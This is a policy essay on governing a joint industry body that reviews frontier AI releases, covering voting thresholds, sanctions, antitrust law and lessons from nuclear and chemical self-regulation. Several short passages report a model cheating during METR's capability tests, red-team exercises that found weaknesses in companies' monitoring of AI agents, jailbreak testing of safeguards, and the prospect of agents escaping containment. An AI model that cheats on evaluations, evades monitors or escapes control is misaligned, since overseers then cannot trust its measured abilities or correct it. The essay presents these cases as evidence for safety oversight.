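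Discussion may reduce the problem, because reviewers who tell each other what they saw don't have to infer it from how the others might vote. But Feddersen says in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". Written findings would help too, since a reviewer who has recorded a worrying result cannot quietly vote as if she had never seen it.

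A single reviewer's objection should still have some effect. Under the appeal procedure proposed earlier, a reviewer who disagrees with a clearance can refer it to a second panel. Suppose that panel also has five independent reviewers and blocks on three flags. If every dissenter in the example made a referral, the body would catch 99.6% of dangerous models and wrongly block 9.4% of safe ones, but it would have to review 61% of safe models twice. If a referral required two dissenters, the body would catch 99.0%, wrongly block 7.0%, and review only about 20% of safe models twice. Requiring two dissenters looks better for routine cases, though the results under either rule would be worse than these estimates if the second panel relied on the same tests as the first.

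### How steel makers packed a vote

A majority rule protects a body only if the people in the majority are there to judge the evidence. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American organisation with more than 31,500 members, learned this in 1980. It publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law.

The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, known as conduit. A company called Carlon wanted it to allow plastic conduit too. Plastic was cheaper to install and more flexible, but there was scientific reason to worry that it might give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires. An expert panel first rejected Carlon's proposal, then approved it after further tests. No single interest could hold more than a third of the panel's seats, according to the appeals court's opinion in the case, *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube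 & Conduit Corporation* (Lumbard, 1987).

The association had no such limit on its final vote. A simple majority of members at the annual meeting would decide, and anyone who had been a member for 30 days could take part. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, signed up 155 people, including the wife of its national sales director. Together, the steel companies recruited 230 voters and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal at the meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390.

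Carlon appealed to the association's board, which ruled that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without violating them. Carlon's parent company then sued. A jury found that Allied had subverted the process and set damages at $3.8 million, which were tripled by law. It also found that Allied had acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Allied's claim to immunity by seven votes to two. Allied had argued that it was in effect lobbying governments, which competition law permits. The dissenting justices largely agreed, because states adopted such codes almost unchanged. The majority held that Allied had gone beyond trying to persuade an independent body by organising the vote itself. The majority also held that obeying the association's rules was no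 defence if those rules failed to keep economic interests from biasing the result. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, which suggests that the steel companies delayed the product more than they protected the public.

A two-thirds rule would have made it easier for the steel companies to block the proposal. Without their 230 recruits, the vote would have been 390 to 164 in favour of plastic, or about 70%. They needed 227 recruits to win under simple majority, but would have needed only 32 under a two-thirds rule. Supermajority requirements protect existing rules, including those that favour an incumbent.

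A board of 15 is harder to pack than an open meeting, but a frontier developer could pay the fees of startups it has invested in and have them elect the small developers' director. The by-laws should fix the list of voters well before an election, give linked companies one vote between them, and bar members' meetings from overturning technical findings.

### Weighted votes

Some members may demand votes in proportion to their size. In the earlier example, company A had $60 billion of the five members' combined $100 billion in AI revenue. Weighting votes by revenue would let A win every majority vote alone, including one on its own model.

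Weighting votes by skill makes more sense. If reviewers' errors are independent and each reviewer is equally accurate on dangerous and safe models, the best weight for a reviewer who is right with probability *p* is proportional to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Compared with a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, one who is right 90% of the time should get about 1.6 times as much weight, and one who is right 60% of the time about 0.3 times as much. But confirmed dangerous models are rare, so a new body would have little evidence of how accurate each reviewer is. Weighting would also lead to arguments about whose weight should go up. Equal votes for carefully chosen reviewers are probably good enough at first.

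### Reverse consensus

World trade law offers a way to stop an interested party from vetoing a finding. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, governments could adopt a panel's report on a dispute only by consensus, so the losing side could block it. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, the European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that this might seem "illogical".

The World Trade Organization, which replaced the old arrangement in 1995, reversed the rule for some decisions. Its members still take most decisions in disputes by consensus, as WTO rules require, but they set up panels, adopt reports and authorise retaliation by what Japan's trade ministry, METI, calls the "negative consensus method". Under this method, a request or report goes through unless every participating member opposes it. The winning side will almost never oppose a report in its favour, so adoption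 is close to automatic.

A joint body could use reverse consensus, under which its reviewers' finding stands unless all nine independent directors of the proposed board reject it. Suppose the reviewers use the three-flag rule and each director judges as accurately as a reviewer, again independently. Reverse consensus would then block 94.2% of dangerous models, compared with 12.6% under ordinary consensus, where all nine directors must approve a finding of danger. It would also reduce wrongful blocks slightly, from 5.8% with the reviewers alone to 5.0%.

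Reverse consensus also makes the reviewers' mistakes very hard to correct. Letting six of the nine directors overturn a finding would be a reasonable compromise. In the same example, the body would still block 93.9% of dangerous models, while wrongful blocks would fall to 0.5%. The real improvement would be smaller, because directors would mostly be reading the reviewers' reports. Five directors should be enough to turn a clearance into a delay, since requiring six would let four lenient directors preserve a bad clearance.

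### Matching the rule to the decision

A joint body should set a low voting threshold for decisions where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, and a higher one for decisions where a mistake could ruin a company.

| Decision | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Any three independent directors |
| Change a standard | Eight of the 15 directors, at least five of them independent |
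| Delay a release | Three of five reviewers, unless six of the nine independent directors reject the finding |
| Admit a member | Staff apply published criteria, unless six of the nine independent directors reject the decision |
| Expel a member | Six of the nine independent directors, after a written hearing |
| Coordinate a slowdown | Six of the nine independent directors recommend it, and each company decides whether to join |

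An inquiry that finds nothing takes only some staff time, so a minority should be able to start one. The body should keep it confidential at first, because news of an inquiry can hurt a company as much as a finding against it.

A change to a standard should need a simple majority of the 15 votes, including at least five independent votes. If it needed ten votes, the six industry directors could block any stricter test by voting together. Developers need stable rules, but a simple majority with enough notice gives them most of the stability that a supermajority would. Requiring five independent votes stops the industry directors from weakening a standard with the help of just two others. The new version should apply only to models that developers submit after it takes effect, unless the old test has leaked or missed a serious danger.

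Reviewers' votes alone should not settle an expulsion, because the decision depends on a company's conduct as well as technical evidence. The case for requiring six votes is that expulsion is hard to undo and competitors may profit from it. The risk is that four friendly independent directors can keep a member in, regardless of what it does.

A slowdown is a different case because it restricts companies that have done nothing wrong. Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate one "if deemed necessary", which leaves open who would decide. Requiring every company to agree would give the least worried one a veto, while letting a majority impose a slowdown might make the others leave. The companies could agree that a slowdown begins once a specified group has signed, such as four of the five largest developers. It should expire after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless they renew it, because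 competitors may find reasons to prolong an arrangement that suits them.

### When the body cannot decide

Directors may be absent or evenly split, and a review may run out of time. The by-laws need a default for each case, and Hassabis does not supply any.

Whatever happens to a model when the body fails to decide, someone gains from preventing a decision. If the model goes on sale when time runs out, its developer can submit documents late, and sympathetic directors can stay away to prevent a quorum. If the model stays blocked, a rival can keep asking for one more test. A tie could also leave the review undecided, because the safeguards proposed earlier deny the chair a casting vote.

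Firm deadlines can also affect the quality of a decision. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that new drugs the US regulator approved in the two months before its deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than those it approved at other times. Staff at the regulator disputed the data. Still, a joint body should expect some reviewers to treat doubtful results more generously as a deadline approaches.

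Passing undecided cases to a public authority would avoid some of this, if a suitable one existed. The federal agency Amodei wants would have the power from its first day to block a release, as Axios reports, so it could settle a deadlock. A voluntary body of the kind Hassabis proposes would at first have no one above it to impose a verdict.

Without such an agency, the default could depend on who caused the delay and what reviewers had already found:

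- **The developer withheld access or documents:** The clock stops, and the verdict is "no finding" if the problem continues.
- **The body is late and no reviewer has flagged the model:** The body gets ten more business days. After that, the developer may release the model to a limited group of vetted customers while testing continues.
- **The body is late and at least one reviewer has flagged the model:** The appeal panel takes over and has ten business days to decide. The model stays on hold until it does.
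- **The directors split evenly:** The reviewers' finding stands.

These defaults would make stalling less rewarding but would not prevent it. A rival could delay a clean model's release to its first customers by at most ten business days, and a developer would gain nothing by withholding a file.

The appeal panel also needs a default rule for filling its seats when members cannot agree on appointments. At the WTO, governments can appeal a panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, which can uphold, change or reverse it (Murrill, *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*). Reverse consensus kept any single government from blocking the Appellate Body's reports, but appointing its members still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear cases. A government that lost before a panel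 could then stop the report from taking effect by filing an appeal that no one could hear. A joint body could prevent this by letting appeal panel members serve until their replacements arrive, and by filling any seat that stays empty for 30 days by lot from a list of scientists approved in advance.

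## How can the body bind its members, and what does competition law allow?

Voluntary membership can fail because companies join for the label and change very little, or because they leave as soon as a verdict harms them more than membership benefits them. Researchers have studied the first problem most closely in the American chemical industry.

### What Responsible Care achieved without penalties

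A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes listed over 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code required "ongoing" reductions but no specific amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year.

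King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with that expected of a plant of the same size making similar products. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the industry association. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure, although the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled anyone for failing to follow its codes.

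A simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead, because companies that find it hard to cut pollution may be the keenest to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using conditions at a company's other plants. For example, local pressure in New Jersey might push a company to join, but it would not directly reduce pollution at the company's plant in Louisiana. Their final analysis, of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. An earlier draft with fewer plants found no reliable average effect, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

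The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Using a second method, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. A company will follow good advice that saves it money, even if nobody forces it to. If the same is true in AI, a body without penalties could help developers keep their agents contained, since an escape embarrasses the developer and can lead regulators to step in. It would probably do less to prevent models from helping strangers commit crimes.

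Members may also benefit from the label without earning it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up its programme. That could be because safety improved, but it could also be because the label reassured people.

### What outside certification changed

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to get certification from an outside auditor, but two studies found that this made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

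The auditors mainly checked whether a company had the required management system, so a company with good paperwork could pass despite high emissions. Certification may also have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. Either way, the result is a concern for SAFA, which plans to certify auditors. An AI auditor should have to report results, such as how often a safeguard failed, and a bad result should have a consequence.

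### When a member would rather leave

Suppose membership is worth $20 million a year to a developer, and the yearly discount factor is again 0.7. Permanent membership is then worth 20/(1 − 0.7), or about $67 million. If each month of delay costs the developer $30 million, it will accept a one-month delay to remain a member, but it will leave rather than accept a three-month delay, which would cost $90 million. The body would therefore lose members over serious verdicts.

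A deposit would help keep the developer from leaving. If it had put $30 million in escrow and would forfeit that money by leaving, the total cost of leaving would be about $97 million, and it would accept the three-month delay. These figures are invented, and delaying a leading model could easily cost far more than any deposit a company would agree to. The by-laws could also require six months' notice and hold a departing member to verdicts on any model it submitted before the notice period ended.

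### Which sanctions reach a company that never joined?

| Sanction | Against a member | Against a company that never joined |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a verdict | Works if customers or officials care | Only after release, using the public version |
| Suspension or expulsion | Takes away the label and shared information | No effect |
| Contract penalty | Works best if the money is already in escrow | No effect |
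| Condition set by a cloud provider | Works if the company rents its computing | The same |
| Condition set by an insurer or large customer | Works if the company needs the cover or the contract | The same |
| Referral to government | Depends on the government's powers | The same |

Publishing a member's breaches is the easiest sanction to impose and probably the best place to start. Expulsion has limited force because it removes a careless company from the only body that was inspecting it. Members can also agree to financial penalties by contract, but American courts enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, not if it is meant to punish.

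Sanctions on developers outside the body all depend on third parties. A cloud provider could refuse to host a model that the body has not cleared, but this would hurt startups most and would hardly affect Google, which owns its data centres. Insurers are more promising because they lose money if the tests are wrong, though a very rich developer can do without insurance. Large customers, including government departments, can refuse to buy an unreviewed model. None of these sanctions would stop people from downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines.

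Referring members to the regulator worked in the nuclear industry. King and Lenox report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, twice showed its assessments of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and that regulation limited competition among them. An AI body might also have few members, but they would compete hard. It could refer a dangerous model to the government today, but the government would have to decide what powers it had to act.

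### Why an agreement to delay a product is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court asks whether there was an agreement and, if so, whether it was unreasonable. Anyone who wins damages gets three times their loss.

A developer that delays its own model is safe under competition law because it has agreed nothing with its rivals. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They allege that the companies did it together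 and say this makes subscriptions less valuable. Fortune adds that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is that three executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it, which may not be enough. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to set out facts that suggest an actual agreement rather than just similar behaviour, and praising an essay does not commit anyone to a date. A joint body would remove this difficulty for future plaintiffs, because its members would have signed a contract and its minutes would record every delay. The companies would then have to show that the arrangement was reasonable.

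Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without a detailed inquiry. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved this benefit in a less restrictive way.

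Safety can be a weak defence for an agreement that limits competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it was up to Congress to decide whether competition is good for the public, and the engineers could not decide that for themselves by agreeing not to compete.

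An agreement that nobody will release a stronger model before June is close to what the engineers did. A common test is much easier to defend, because it gives customers information they could not get on their own. A release review falls between the two. The legally safest approach is for the body to publish a finding and let each developer decide what to do, but this is also the weakest way to bind members. The deposit described above would make verdicts more effective but also increase the legal risk.

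### What courts say about standards and exclusion

A company that fails a review, or that the body never admits, may sue as an excluded competitor. The closest precedent for a clearance that cloud providers enforce is *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A manufacturer alleged that a gas association had denied its heater a seal of approval after unfair tests that competitors influenced. Gas utilities belonged to the association and would not supply gas for a heater without the seal. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. A model needs computing power much as a heater needs gas, so each cloud provider should decide for itself whether to require a clearance, and should be able to accept other evidence of safety.

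*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) is the main case on fair procedure. Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who did not belong to the exchange, relied on private telephone lines to firms that did. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect him without a hearing and refused to tell him why. It argued that federal securities law made it responsible for policing its members. The Supreme Court held that this role exempted the exchange from competition law only as far as necessary to make the securities law work. Nothing in that law required the exchange to act in secret, so it should have told Silver of the charges, explained them and let him answer.

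*Silver* is less demanding for a purely private body than people sometimes assume. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court held that a buying cooperative did not break the law merely by expelling a shop without a hearing. The first question was whether the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. A body that included most frontier developers, and whose clearance large customers required, might well meet that test, so it should give notice, reasons and a chance to reply in every case. The draft finding, written reply and appeal proposed earlier would provide these.

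Good written procedures are not enough if the people using them are biased. ASME lost the Hydrolevel case because the officials who wrote its ruling had a stake in the outcome, and Allied Tube was liable even though it had followed the association's voting rules.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection by requiring courts to judge their standards work by the rule of reason. It also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss, if the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting the work. The law's protection extends to checking whether a product conforms to a standard, so it might cover a safety evaluation.

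The law protects a qualifying organisation but not the companies that take part in it. It does not cover agreements on prices or on dividing up a market, and it probably would not cover a coordinated slowdown either. To qualify, an AI body must be open, balance the interests involved, offer an appeal and work by consensus, meaning general agreement rather than unanimity. A body run by three developers alone would struggle to meet these requirements.

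### What developers and officials said in 2026

The developers disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", while Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both could be right, since Altman may have meant testing and Amodei was also writing about the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

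Officials have been wary. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). A joint body should therefore keep launch dates and prices away from rivals, so the secrecy rules proposed for reviews would also reduce the legal risk.

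Companies have had little official guidance since 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of an antitrust case could deter companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good. The September lawsuit makes that fear more reasonable, whatever the lawsuit's merits.

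A joint body can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The department resumed these letters on July 8, 2026, after issuing none since early 2021 (Morrison Foerster, *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, 2026). Applicants must hand over all relevant data. Replies used to take three to six months and may now take longer because the Antitrust Division is short of staff.

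A favourable letter would be worth having, but it does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. The department can also change its position if the facts change. SAFA's founders should probably ask about the narrowest version of their plan first. A letter that approved common tests and auditor certification would let them start work while they argued about stronger measures.

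### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It exempts an agreement that meets four conditions: the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard will normally be lawful if anyone affected can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore it, and access to it is on fair terms.

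Two cases show how the European Commission treats agreements on product quality. In 1999 it let European washing machine manufacturers agree to stop making their least efficient models, partly because buyers would save on electricity. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

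The washing-machine decision helps a joint AI body more than anything in American law does, because the Commission accepted that rivals could jointly take a product off the market. The body would still have to show that delaying a release was indispensable. Under the diesel case, developers may agree on a minimum safety standard, but they may not agree to refrain from exceeding it.

### When government makes a private verdict binding

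FINRA can bind its members because Congress gave it legal backing. Under a 1938 law, private associations of brokers can register with the SEC, and almost every brokerage that deals with the public now has to join FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. Courts have often held that this kind of supervision displaces competition law, so similar government backing for an AI body would stop members from leaving and also reduce the risk of competition lawsuits.

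No federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation for AI developers and oversee it, so Congress would have to create that authority. Kahn describes the SEC as the only agency with such authority in any industry, which is slightly too strong because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for futures traders. Kahn also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory.

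Even Congress cannot give a private body unlimited power, but courts usually allow one to help an agency as long as the agency stays in charge. FINRA tested that limit when it tried to expel a Utah brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not enforce an expulsion before the SEC had a chance to review it, because the brokerage might go out of business before the SEC acted.

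Horse racing has produced a longer dispute. In 2020 Congress set up a private authority to write and enforce safety rules for the sport under the FTC. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules, so Congress gave it the power to change them. In 2024 the same court ruled against the authority's enforcement powers, while two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider in light of a decision it had just made. That decision upheld a telephone subsidy fund that a private company helps to run, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

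An AI law could avoid most of this trouble by treating the joint body's verdict as a recommendation. A federal agency could have five business days to adopt or reject a recommended delay, and the model would stay on hold during that time. The agency would need enough technical staff to judge the recommendations itself. If it approved them all automatically, a court might conclude that the private body was making the decisions.

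### State and federal bills

State backing also does not automatically exempt a body run by competitors from competition law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), a state board controlled by practising dentists had ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from federal competition law, because the state had not actively supervised it. If a state gave legal force to the verdicts of an AI body run by developers, it would likewise have to supervise those verdicts for the body to be immune.

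California legislators proposed two ways to give private reviewers an official role. SB 813, from 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. In an early version, certification gave a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would give developers a strong incentive to join without penalising those that stayed out, but it would be dangerous if the certificate were easy to get, because injured people would lose their claims. AB 1405 would only set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill became law in 2025.

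Illinois legislators had already passed SB 315, a safety bill for frontier models, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal law in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft included independent verification organisations, a role that a joint body or the auditors it certifies might fill. It would also have restricted state laws for three years.

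In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that spend heavily on AI research and would require independent assessments of them, according to a co-sponsor quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a power to issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could request a fast hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day.

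These powers would apply to all covered developers, including those that had not joined an industry body, which no private sanction can do. Under the bill, Anthropic would also have had a hearing in June if the government had acted because of imminent catastrophic risk. The new procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk, though they might still try to justify an order on other grounds, such as export control.

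The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models, which could leave bills like SB 813 with little effect in that area. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as introduced on July 23 and pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Until Congress passes something like it, a developer that rejects a joint body's verdict can legally release its model unless it has signed a contract forbidding the release or the government intervenes.

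## How does such a body earn trust?

A joint body is reliable if its verdicts are usually right, and credible if people believe them. A well-known chair or a unanimous board can make it credible without improving its tests. A careful body can also be right for years while governments ignore it, because it cannot show them that it is right.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 shows how easily people can confuse the two. OpenAI reported that outside attackers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute had also examined the model but could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anyone who heard only that government experts had tested GPT-5.5 would probably have assumed they had checked the safeguards customers would get. Those safeguards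 may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account.

### Signs an outsider can check

An adverse finding against a powerful member is hard to fake, because the body loses goodwill and possibly money by issuing it. A lack of adverse findings is informative too. If one model in ten is dangerous, as before, the five reviewers from the voting example, who block a model on three flags, would clear 20 models in a row only about 4% of the time. A body that has cleared all of its first 20 models should therefore explain why. There may be a good explanation, since developers might fix or withdraw weak models when they know a review is coming. Outsiders should also check which developers receive the adverse findings, because a body that delays only startups' models gives no evidence of how it would treat Google's.

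METR, the nonprofit evaluator, already has a record of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR's *Updates* also list two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found new weaknesses both times.

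Published methods let readers see how much a result depends on the tester's choices. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The published report included the embarrassing finding about cheating, but readers can't know whether anything was removed. A joint body has to keep some test questions secret, but it can publish how it writes, scores and retires them.

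Recorded dissents are useful because later events may prove the dissenter right. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman added a personal appendix to the official commission's report. He wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

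Having a second team repeat a test shows whether the result depends on who ran it. The second team should get the same model and instructions but not the first team's results. Competent teams will sometimes disagree, so a body that never reports a disagreement is probably repeating few tests or not reporting what it finds.

Reviewers could also estimate the chance that each model they clear will cause a serious incident within six months. The body could publish these forecasts after the six months and grade them with the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)². Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if an incident happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

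Suppose two of 20 cleared models cause incidents. Reviewers who gave every model a 10% chance score 0.09. Reviewers who gave 40% to four models, including those two, and 2.5% to the other 16 get a better score of about 0.05. Both groups expected two incidents in total, but the second better predicted which models would cause them. The score can't cover blocked models, because the block may have prevented an incident, and a score based on only 20 models could be mostly luck.

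### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the utilities believed that another accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry.

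INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches people work, then tells the plant's chief executive what it found. INPO rates plants from 1, the best, to 5. It showed the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew its rating and had reason to be angry.

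The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of this system. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a confidential letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, in January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

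INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and rated it 5 a year later. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were defensive, so he wrote again, sent a team back and met the two top executives privately. In October 1986 inspectors saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

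This may be the shutdown that King and Lenox say followed INPO's decision to show the regulator its assessment. If so, INPO gets less credit in Pate's chronology, which attributes the shutdown order to the reports of sleeping operators. INPO's latest rating of the plant had gone up.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate bypassed the chief executive and told a committee of the company's board that the company had not fundamentally changed how it ran nuclear plants. In September inspectors returned Peach Bottom's rating to 5. The company at first refused to let INPO see its interviews about the sleeping operators, but Pate insisted. In December his staff read that at least one witness had said everyone in the control room was once asleep at the same time.

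Austin resigned on February 3, 1988, after INPO's criticism became public, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group. His letter to the NRC was dated five days earlier. The company was also under pressure from the regulator. The previous September, the NRC's chairman had publicly scolded its executives and told them that the plant would not restart soon, as Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported.

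INPO had identified bad management years before the shutdown, which is good evidence that its inspectors knew what to look for. But more than two years of private warnings did not fix the problem, and the October 1986 inspection did not uncover the sleeping. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the company needed a regulator's permission to reopen.

### Was INPO right to keep its ratings secret?

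The case for secrecy is that people admit mistakes more readily if they don't expect newspapers to report them. A utility might also lend its best staff to inspections more willingly if the inspection reports could not become evidence in a lawsuit. The disadvantage was that people who lived near the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had no way of knowing that the industry's own inspectors had given it the lowest rating.

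The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the NRC for reports it held from INPO. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally release such material. The public therefore had to trust both organisations. But the NRC could read INPO's work and had its own inspectors at the plants, so INPO was never the only judge of whether a plant was safe.

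Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities earned more when their plants ran without interruption.

A joint AI body has similar reasons to keep near-miss reports secret, but not its verdicts on products that millions of people use. If it kept those verdicts from government as well as the public, no outsider could tell whether it was doing its job.

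### Which of INPO's conditions does AI share?

| Condition | American nuclear power in the 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | One accident threatened every plant | One company's accident can bring rules for all, as in Australia |
| Competition | Most utilities had local monopolies | Developers compete for the same customers |
| Regulator | The NRC could close a plant | Officials have intervened, but under disputed powers |
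| Insurance | A mutual insurer used INPO's ratings | No mutual insurer covers the industry |
| Shared liability | Reactor owners had to help pay for a major accident at another's plant | Developers have no such duty |
| Pace of change | Plants ran for decades | A model may lead the market for months |

AI companies share a reputation, but they meet few of the other conditions. The difference in competition matters most for peer inspections. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to train operators, but an OpenAI engineer who improved Anthropic's testing might help Anthropic win customers.

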